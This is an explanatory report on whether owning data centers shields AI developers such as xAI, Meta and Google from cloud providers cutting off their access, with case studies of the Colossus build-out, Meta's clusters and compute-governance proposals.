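# How far owning its data centers protects an AI developer from a cloud cutoff

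## What a cloud cutoff does and what ownership removes

Companies that develop large AI models do most of their work on specialized computers in data centers, and many rent those computers from a cloud company. A cloud cutoff happens when the provider refuses, suspends or ends that access. It matters most to frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, because few other firms need so many machines at once. OpenAI and Anthropic predominantly use rented capacity, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Google, Meta and xAI (the builder of the Colossus cluster, now part of SpaceX) run their models mostly on chips that they or their parent companies hold, which no cloud company can switch off. How much this protects them depends on what a cutoff does and which parts of a cluster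 the developer owns.

### The hardware and its owners

Accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, are built for the arithmetic of AI. A cluster is many accelerators networked to work on one job. That job may be training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, or inference, in which the finished model responds to users. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of accelerators for months.

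Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion dataset, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect performance on real jobs. Data center size is usually given in megawatts, often of IT power, which is the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so companies' megawatt figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

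The largest data center owners, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some hyperscalers also rent capacity from other companies. Meta has rented from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, so a developer with a Microsoft contract may be using computers that a third company could switch off.

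### How a provider stops a customer's work

To cut off a developer, a cloud provider first has to know which customer it is. Cloud companies hold each customer's name, billing address, payment details and the internet addresses it connects from. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, that customers can fake much of this. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already proposed that the US government demand more information from the largest customers, modeled on banks' customer checks: proof of incorporation, a list of directors, the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and a statement of what the computing power is for. A provider can usually identify a well-known frontier developer, though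 a firm with something to hide could use shell companies or split its orders among several providers.

Providers have a harder time establishing what a customer is doing. A provider knows which hardware a customer has booked and for how long, and it can usually measure power draw and network traffic, but it does not normally look at code or data. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use the available information to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate how many operations a job has used. The provider cannot tell from this information what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

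A provider may also decide to cut off a customer, for its own reasons or a government's. Under its standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability, has seriously broken the agreement or has not paid. AWS may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may also end it at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which seems to include requests made without a court order. Frontier developers presumably negotiate their own contracts, which may limit the provider's powers more.

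Microsoft made such a decision publicly in 2025. On August 6, The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content, and had found evidence for parts of the newspaper's account. On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He also acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments, which suggests that a provider that keeps such commitments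 may have to learn from outsiders how customers are using its services.

When Google Cloud suspends a project for breaking its terms, running workloads shut down, users lose access and the owner receives an email explaining how to appeal. Google marks the project for deletion after nine months of suspension. Suspending a billing account, for missed payments or suspected fraud, stops everything attached to that account. Heim and colleagues rate this kind of account-level shutdown as highly feasible, and providers already use it widely. As of 2024, providers could not shut down only a dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because that would require looking at the customer's code or data. Short of a full shutdown, a provider can reduce the number of machines available or turn off a particular job.

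Recovery takes much longer than suspension, as the hosting company Railway found in May 2026 when an automated action at Google wrongly suspended its account and many others. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the first alarms came at 22:10 UTC and account access returned at 22:29, but the machines stayed off. The first storage disk came back at 23:09, computing instances began to recover only at 01:30, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the incident.

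The damage from a cutoff would depend on what the developer was running in the cloud. Inference would stop at once, along with the products built on it. A training run could resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, if the developer could still access it. AWS normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but it doesn't promise this when it terminates the contract for cause or to satisfy a government.

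A customer with copies elsewhere can try another provider. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Israeli unit had backed up its data before Microsoft acted. The unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to intelligence sources in a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Stored phone calls are fairly easy to move. A developer in the middle of a frontier training run would need tens of thousands of free accelerators on one network, and a rival provider is unlikely to have that many available. Finished models are easier to move, especially when the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

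### What a developer can own or rent

A working cluster needs chips, a building, a power supply and staff, and a developer can own some of these and get the rest from other companies. The chips may also have more than one owner. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data center developers share ownership of some sites it attributes to an AI company, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one transaction).

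| What the cluster needs | How a developer rents it | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | As a cloud service | The hyperscaler or neocloud, by suspending the account |
| Chips | On lease, installed in the developer's own cluster | The leasing company or its lenders, typically after missed payments |
| Building | As a tenant of a data center company | The landlord, by ending or not renewing the lease |
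| Power supply | From a utility, or from hired generators on the site | The utility or grid operator, or the generators' owner |
| Operating staff | Through a contractor that runs the site | The contractor, or a government with authority over it |

Some suppliers can withdraw service much faster than others. A cloud provider can cut off a developer remotely within minutes. A landlord or leasing company normally has to give notice and may have to go to court, and the developer's machines keep running in the meantime. Power can go off as fast as a cloud account, and almost every developer depends on an outside supplier for it.

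In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a site under a foreign government's legal authority. They conclude that a country does not secure control over its computing by building data centers at home if a foreign company runs them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that buys its own chips but relies on a contractor's staff to run them.

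### What changes when the developer owns the cluster

The main argument for ownership is that an owner has no outside provider that can refuse it service. In a cutoff, a second company has to know the customer, make a judgment and close the account, and a developer that runs its own cluster has no such company above it. Egan and Heim made the same comparison about exports to China. They wrote that a provider can restrict or shut off rented computing power at any stage, but nobody can take back a chip after its export or control what its buyer does with it. A government that wants to stop an owner has to act against the owner directly, under whatever legal powers it has.

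To be protected from a cloud cutoff, an AI developer must own more than its chips. Part of Railway's service ran on its own hardware, which stayed up throughout the suspension. But the software that supplied Railway's network with the location of each customer's program ran in Google's cloud. The network used saved routes at first, but these began to expire at 22:35, and customers could no longer reach programs that were still running on Railway's own machines. An AI developer that owned its chips but rented the systems that schedule jobs or let engineers log in would be vulnerable to the same failure.

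When an AI lab is part of a large company, its parent acts as a kind of cloud provider. Epoch AI points out that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other internal work. Google's management could presumably shrink the lab's share further, but that would be an internal decision, and an outsider who wanted it would have to persuade or compel Google.

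When a developer owns its data centers, a regulator that planned to work through cloud companies loses more than the ability to cut off access. Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. A securer protects models and data against theft. A record keeper stores information on who used how much computing power. A verifier checks customers' identities and what they report about their work. An enforcer limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules.

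Security barely depends on the provider being a separate company. A developer that owns its data centers has every reason to guard its own models, even if it gives up the expertise that a large cloud company spreads over many customers. Record keeping is weaker under ownership, because the developer's engineers still log which jobs ran where, but no other company holds billing records that the developer cannot alter. Verification needs a separate party because its value comes from comparing the developer's statements with someone else's measurements. Enforcement also needs one, because it consists of one company refusing to serve another.

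### Whether a company can enforce rules against itself

Heim and colleagues count companies that use their computers mainly in-house, such as Meta, as compute providers. They argue that an AI company should not escape a provider's duties by labeling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to identify itself as a customer. Egan and Heim had earlier suggested only that it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use as well.

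Reporting rules seem able to cover clusters that a developer owns. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, told companies to report the existence and location of any cluster above a set size, including clusters they kept for themselves. Outsiders can partly check such reports because a large cluster leaves traces in chip sales and electricity use.

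Enforcement is much harder to carry over to a developer that owns its data centers. A cloud company that cuts off a developer loses a customer, perhaps a very large one, whereas a developer that shuts down its own cluster loses its research and products, and the managers who would give the order would answer for the loss. Heim and colleagues themselves see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where provider and developer are one firm, or where investment ties them closely, as with Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. Cloud providers therefore differ in how independent they are from the developers they serve, and some have a strong interest in those developers' success.

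Much of this thinking is modeled on banking, where the precedent is discouraging. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. A developer that must report on itself, and then stop its own work, has a stronger motive to ignore problems than those banks, which only had to report on their customers.

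Companies do obey rules that hurt their business when they expect an inspector to catch violations. But the inspector is then what makes the rule effective, and requiring a developer to enforce the rule against itself adds little to an ordinary order to the developer. A developer might also halt a training run because it fears liability or the model itself, but that is its own decision, and it could also decide to continue.

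Heim and colleagues' remedies mostly restore outside oversight. They propose external scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep the provider sufficiently independent of the developer, and they suggest tying compliance to an operating license or to the supply of cutting-edge chips. Withholding chips comes closest to a cutoff in severity, but it acts slowly because the developer keeps the chips it already has.

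## How xAI built Colossus in months

In the spring of 2024 xAI, then a year old, depended on a cloud provider, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. According to Data Center Dynamics, it apparently rented about 16,000 Nvidia H100s from Oracle. By early September it had its own cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, named Colossus, which Nvidia called the largest AI supercomputer in the world. A much larger second cluster, Colossus 2, followed across town in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 SpaceX, which xAI's founder Elon Musk also runs, bought xAI and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI.

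### The first cluster

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company was told that the project would take 24 months. xAI decided to run the project itself and cut whatever it thought unnecessary. It avoided constructing a new building by leasing an empty Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, which had 785,000 square feet of floor space and a large gas main. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced the plan in early June. Teslarati reported that the chamber called the project the largest investment in the city's history by a company new to the area.

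The factory had far too little electricity. In July 2024 it could draw 8 megawatts from the grid, and its substation could deliver 50 at most. xAI had asked for a total of 150 megawatts. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article by the data center services company Introl, gives the same figure for the original cluster's power. If 100,000 chips needed 150 megawatts, 8 megawatts would have run only about 5,000 of them.

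xAI made up the difference with on-site power. It brought in portable gas-fired generators, at least one of them rated at 16 megawatts, and was still relying on them in September. Introl counts 35 turbines at the site after its later expansion, able to produce 420 megawatts between them. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, supplied Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. These smooth the load when thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together and demand jumps faster than a turbine can follow. xAI also built a 150-megawatt substation for the city's utility. According to Introl this took 97 days, for a job that would normally take two and a half years.

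Dell and Supermicro each supplied about half of the racks, and the cluster filled four halls of 25,000 chips each. Nvidia provided the chips and the network that joined them. NVIDIA (2024) reported that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Those 19 days cover only the last stage of construction, when the building, cooling and some of the power were already in place. A training job can also start on part of a cluster while technicians are still installing the rest.

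### What the 122 days measure

The build time most often repeated is 122 days. In a September 2, 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk wrote that the team had brought the cluster online that weekend and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish", but he did not say what counted as the start. The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Says He Has Built World's Most Powerful AI Supercomputer* counts from the beginning of construction to the same weekend, which would mean construction began in the first days of May. xAI's timeline also starts with groundbreaking in May 2024. Nvidia says the 122 days covered both the building and the supercomputer, but gives no dates.

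Training may have started well before the 122 days were over. On July 22 Musk called the Memphis cluster a significant advantage in training the world's most powerful AI by December. If training began around then, the 19 days Nvidia reported between the first rack's arrival and the start of training would put that arrival in early July, about two months after groundbreaking. However the 122 days are counted, they exclude the time xAI spent raising money, finding the factory and securing the chips.

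It is also unclear how much of the cluster was working when Musk announced it. TechRadar quoted a Tom's Hardware article arguing that xAI's 14 generators could not power all 100,000 chips and that new clusters of this size take time to debug. xAI probably installed the cluster in about four months and took somewhat longer to get full use of it.

xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Its timeline puts that milestone in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The two building periods add up to only 214 days, so the 92-day count must have started about two months after the September announcement. Nine months for 200,000 chips is still very fast.

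### The second cluster

xAI started on Colossus 2 within weeks. On March 7, 2025, it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis and 100 acres of adjacent land. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by August 22, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. By their estimate xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the data center builder Crusoe 15.

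Cooling capacity does not show that chips are running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a log of the site's growth compiled from satellite images, drone footage and company filings, reports that the first large block of chips was online by October 19, 2025. That is about seven and a half months after the purchase, so the second project took longer than the first to get chips running. But its first block was also larger, with about 110,000 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, equivalent to 278,000 H100s. The original Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s.

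Electricity was again the main difficulty, and this time xAI generated most of it in another state. The turbines at the first site had met strong local opposition, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber said there would be none in Memphis for the second site. In Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Elon Musk*, Musk said "permit issues in Tennessee" had forced the company across the border to Mississippi, "fortunately only a few miles away". In mid-2025 xAI acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. It filled the grounds with gas turbines and ran power lines back to the warehouse.

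xAI did not own all of these turbines. Many came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a company that rents out generating equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that xAI accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts on Solaris's order book. About 240 megawatts stood at the first Colossus, and the other 900 were to belong to a joint venture in which Solaris held 50.1% and xAI 49.9%. xAI had no cloud provider that could cut it off, but it had acquired a power supplier with a majority stake in much of its generating capacity.

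### Permits and lawsuits

A large gas-fired plant in the United States normally needs an air permit before construction starts. Mississippi's regulators decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without one, and xAI used that exemption at Southaven. By July 2026 the regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than twice as many as the company had previously acknowledged, Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The plant could then produce about 1,775 megawatts, which put it among the largest in the state.

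By then the NAACP, the civil rights organization, had sued. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), the group gave notice in February 2026 and filed suit on April 14 against xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that they were running a power plant without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case went on. Its lawyers said xAI had added turbines after receiving the notice.

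On June 15 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and end it on national security grounds. According to Gaffney, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Justice Department lawyers argued that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten that work and American AI innovation.

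Judge Debra Brown of the federal court in northern Mississippi ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but could not end it over the plaintiffs' objection. The Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit despite that objection, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

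On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that its turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such suits are unconstitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. This undercuts xAI's main defense, but neither October ruling decides whether xAI broke the law or orders it to turn anything off.

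In July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). The company therefore has until then to find permanent power for most of the site, even if it wins in court.

Some of Colossus 2's power may come from the grid. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that workers were connecting the cluster to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, for almost a gigawatt of additional power. *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) noted that the utility had not given a size or date for the connection, and that its last documented approval was for somewhat more than 100 megawatts. A connection as large as Musk describes would replace more than half of the turbines' output and make the cluster depend on a utility for that power.

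### When Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt

Musk claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 239 megawatts, about a quarter of that. In a satellite image from January 13, a new array of cooling fans looked almost complete and two more were under construction. But Epoch AI saw no sign that xAI had started using a second block of chips, and left its estimate unchanged. The first new array was running by April 6.

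| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips reported by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | about 110,000 |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 | about 110,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | about 220,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | at least 440,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | not given |

Part of the gap could arise because the figures measure different things. In the Patel interview, Musk spoke of getting "a gigawatt of power online", which may mean generating capacity rather than IT power. The generators also have to cover cooling on the hottest day of the year, and some must stay in reserve for maintenance. Musk estimated that 110,000 GB300s, a slightly later chip than the GB200, need about 300 megawatts of generation, and that 330,000 need about a gigawatt.

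The January claim was premature even by Musk's own rule. With about 110,000 chips running, the site would have needed around 300 megawatts. By his measure, it would have passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, three to five months after the announcement. He may have been counting turbines that xAI had installed but did not yet need, or chips that it had not yet switched on.

As of August 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, about eleven times the computing power of the first Colossus when it opened. The estimate relies heavily on SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which lists the power of the chips' servers in each block. These add up to about 830 megawatts, and Epoch AI's totals are consistently about 14% higher, presumably to cover networking and storage. Epoch AI also calculates that the cooling equipment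 visible in June could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. The true figure could therefore be 5 to 10% below Epoch AI's estimate, which would still make the site close to four times its January size.

*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put the two Colossus clusters at a combined 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 accelerators. Subtracting Colossus 2 leaves about 340 megawatts and 230,000 accelerators for the first site. Ontiveros and colleagues reached nearly the same numbers for the first site a year earlier, using a separate count.

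Epoch AI does not expect another large addition before the end of 2026. It projects that a third building will be complete in late February 2027 and bring the site to about 1.5 gigawatts, if xAI supplements the planned cooling with mobile units. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the pace. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) estimates construction time at about five months for one new Memphis building and about four for another just over the state line. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX could add about 13 gigawatts across all its sites in 2027. But a finished building still needs chips, cooling and power, and the January claim is a reason to wait for evidence of all three before counting the building as computing power.

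### What another developer could copy

The reused buildings are the easiest part to imitate. xAI saved time by taking over a factory, a warehouse and a disused power plant, and any developer with money can look for similar sites. But the buildings may explain only a small part of xAI's speed. If SpaceX can now put up a new one in four or five months, the empty factory saved xAI perhaps a few of the 24 months it was quoted. Similarly, Colossus 2 had its warehouse from the start, yet its computing power did not grow between October and January, while workers were still installing cooling, batteries and turbines.

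Working on everything at once probably saved more time. A cautious builder secures power first, then puts up the building, then orders the chips. At Colossus 2, xAI had racks in place by July 2025, before it had finished the cooling or the power lines from Mississippi. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX's sites now go up so fast that the company often identifies their power supply partway through construction. Other developers could organize their work like this, but expensive chips could sit idle if one part came late, and lenders may not let them take that risk.

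On-site power shortened the schedule most, because it let xAI start before the grid was ready. Other developers are already adopting this approach, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect data centers to have more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power by 2028. But equipment was easier to get for the developers who moved early. xAI alone took two-thirds of Solaris's orders, and Musk told Patel that manufacturers had sold out of turbines through 2030. A developer that follows the same plan now could wait years for turbines.

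xAI's access to chips would be harder to match. Nvidia helped to build the first Colossus and promoted it as a showcase for its networking equipment. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues reported that xAI already had Nvidia's allocation of chips for Colossus 2 and still had to raise the money to pay for them. Most buyers could not expect a supplier with more orders than chips to hold a place for them on those terms.

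Some of what Nvidia provided was open to any customer. *Colossus versus El Capitan* compares the 122 days with the years it took to deliver two US government supercomputers, El Capitan and Frontier. It points out that xAI could move quickly because earlier government projects had paid for much of the hardware and software development. Other developers that buy the same standard systems benefit from that work too.

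Musk's wealth mattered most in 2025, when xAI had almost no revenue from outside his own companies and needed tens of billions of dollars. Ontiveros and colleagues were confident that it would raise the money, partly because Musk could sell or borrow against his shares in Tesla and SpaceX. The merger with SpaceX then gave xAI a much richer parent. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 and spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure that quarter, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026). Google and Meta have comparable resources, but very few of the companies that now rent computing power do.

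The batteries are a smaller advantage. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub, and that SpaceX has been installing more since. Tesla also sells Megapacks to other customers, so the advantage of buying from another Musk company is probably earlier delivery.

Friendly officials are the hardest of xAI's advantages to plan for. Mississippi let the company operate for a year without air permits, and the Justice Department supported it in court. Southaven let xAI have a 51-acre site opposite the power plant for its next data center, in exchange for other land and $40 million. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig. Hoots still voted against the design because so much of the company's other work was unfinished.

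A developer could look for a similar state, as xAI did when Tennessee became difficult, but it would now find more opposition. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that voters in many parts of the country rejected data center projects in the November 3, 2026 elections. Judge Brown's ruling on mobile turbines, if it stands, also removes the exemption that let xAI start generating power in Mississippi before it had a permit.

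## How Meta and Google run AI on their own data centers

xAI had to find a building and a power supply before it could own a cluster. Meta and Google already had both when they began to train large language models, because they had spent years building data centers for social media and search. Each can also give its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs or Google DeepMind, more chips by taking them away from its other businesses.

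### How Meta's clusters grew

Meta needed GPUs to recommend videos before it needed them to train language models. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) writes that short videos became popular on its apps in the late 2010s. To recommend them, it had to rank every uploaded video instead of posts from a user's few hundred friends. It linked GPUs into clusters of about 4,000 to do this. A typical training job in 2022 still used only 128, but language models raised that to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks.

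In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which were among the largest in the world in 2023 (Meta, 2024). Each used all the power available in one data center building, typically a few tens of megawatts. Meta gave the two clusters different kinds of network so its engineers could compare the networks, and used one cluster to train its Llama 3 model. It aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

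A larger cluster needed more power than any one building had. Meta usually puts five or more identical buildings on a site, so it emptied five that were in use and filled them with 129,000 H100s, "all in a matter of months". Workers had to move thousands of racks without causing outages that users would notice. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, as saying it was "extremely expensive" to take down working data centers. Meta could do it only because it had other data centers to take over the work.

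### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's next big cluster, Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is spread over conventional data center buildings, weatherproof tents and space in other companies' buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a log like the one for Colossus 2, puts it at 471 megawatts of IT power and 536,000 H100-equivalents on August 31, 2026, about half the size of Colossus 2.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported that Prometheus was to draw more than a gigawatt in 2026, whereas Epoch AI does not expect a gigawatt of IT power there until the third quarter of 2028. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a site's total power is 20 to 50% above its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. In October, Epoch AI projected 676 megawatts of IT power at Prometheus for the end of November, which would mean roughly 810 to 1,010 megawatts of total power.

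Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years to build, and according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, the tents cut that time by half. The tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, so a power failure is more likely to stop them. This matters less for a training run that can restart from a checkpoint than for a live service.

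Meta also turned to on-site power when the local grid could not supply enough. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* describes two 200-megawatt gas plants that Meta is building with the energy company Williams. Ohio's power siting board approved the first plant in June 2025, and construction began that month, according to a timeline from Cleanview.

By August 2026, infrared drone video showed heat coming from four of the six tents attached to the first gas plant. Twelve more tents, at the northern end of the site, looked complete but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of those twelve to start when the second plant opened in late 2026, and thought the other six might not start until a third plant opened in 2028.

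Meta doesn't own every building at Prometheus. The data center company QTS owns one that is already running, and a second company, Vantage, is finishing three more. Epoch AI's projections imply that each Vantage building will add 64 megawatts, so the three together would account for nearly a fifth of the completed cluster's power capacity.

Hyperion, in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, will be larger but has no working AI chips yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that three of the site's nine buildings were complete in September 2026, apart from some cooling equipment. It projects 1,117 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 megawatts a year later. Those dates depend on when the utility Entergy finishes its gas-fired plants. Meta says the site could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Outside investors will own part of Hyperion through a joint venture.

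### What Meta rents and what a cutoff would cost

Despite this construction, Meta now gets most of its new capacity through other companies. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) counts more than 5 gigawatts of cloud and colocation (rented space and power for one's own machines) contracts that Meta signed in the first half of 2026. Its cloud providers include Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta (2026) told analysts in July that cloud deals were the fastest way to add capacity for 2026 and 2027, because providers have machines ready. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, added that building its own data centers gives Meta more efficiency and control in the long term.

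At the end of March 2026, Meta had $238 billion of contracts it could not cancel, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in one of its quarterly filings. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* puts the total three months later at $349 billion. These totals combine rented cloud capacity with spending on Meta's own servers and data centers, so they don't measure how much capacity another company could switch off.

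A gigawatt of rented IT power would provide about 1.14 million H100-equivalents if it used the same chips as Prometheus. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million at the end of 2025. Meta has added more since then, and Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that its capital spending nearly doubled in a year. The table therefore gives a rough estimate of what Meta would lose if every cloud provider cut it off at once, assuming it owns either 2.3 million H100-equivalents or twice as many.

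| Rented capacity in use | H100-equivalents | Loss if Meta owns 2.3 million | Loss if Meta owns 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 285,000 | 11% | 6% |
| 500 MW | 569,000 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 GW | 1,138,000 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 GW | 2,276,000 | 50% | 33% |

Meta's costs suggest that it was using less than 2 gigawatts of cloud capacity in mid-2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, a price at which 2 gigawatts would cost Meta more than $6 billion a quarter. Meta (2026) reported costs of $42 billion for the second quarter, about $15 billion more than a year earlier. Legal charges and severance accounted for $3.6 billion of the increase, and the rest had to cover higher pay, depreciation and AI services from other companies as well as any increase in cloud spending.

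Half a gigawatt to one gigawatt seems more plausible. In a simultaneous cutoff, Meta would then have lost between a tenth and a third of its computing power, and the potential loss will grow as more of the 2026 contracts begin. A cutoff by Google or CoreWeave alone would take away less, though Google competes with Meta in advertising and AI and might have more reason to refuse it service.

Meta Superintelligence Labs could lose a larger share of its computing power than Meta as a whole. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that most of Meta's added capacity goes to the lab. If the lab used half of Meta's own chips and all of the rented ones, it would lose between a fifth and a half of its computing power in the same cutoff. Meta could make up much of this by taking chips from advertising, though it would lose some revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable reserve of chips.

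### Google's chips and software

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned AI computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's total. Google also has more control over its chips than Meta has. It designs the TPUs it uses to train and run its Gemini models, operates the data centers that hold them, and writes the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chips. Meta gets about four-fifths of its AI computing power from Nvidia chips and the rest from AMD's. It also designs a chip called MTIA, but made relatively few in 2025 and mainly uses them to choose advertisements.

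Google's ownership goes deeper than any other frontier developer's because it doesn't depend on Nvidia for chips, as Meta still does. If Nvidia refused to sell Meta any more chips, Meta's clusters would gradually fall behind. Google could keep expanding without Nvidia, and its main problem would be serving cloud customers who want Nvidia's chips.

Google still depends on other companies to make its TPUs because it has no chip factory. Epoch AI treats the chip company Broadcom as the vendor and uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate how many TPUs Google receives. If production stopped, Google could not add more TPUs.

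Google doesn't have enough computing power for all its plans either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that it rents some from SpaceX, under a three-year contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. This is probably a small part of Google's supply, because even all of the Colossus 2 data center would equal less than a quarter of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

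### How a company moves chips to its laboratory

To give its AI laboratory more machines, the company often only has to change which jobs run on them. Meta runs its data centers with scheduling software called Twine, which can manage millions of machines in one region. *Meta hyperscale infrastructure*, a summary of a paper on these systems, describes how Meta automatically moves work among all its data centers worldwide. If managers raise the laboratory's allowance, the software can give it machines as other jobs end or move elsewhere, without anyone signing a contract or touching the hardware.

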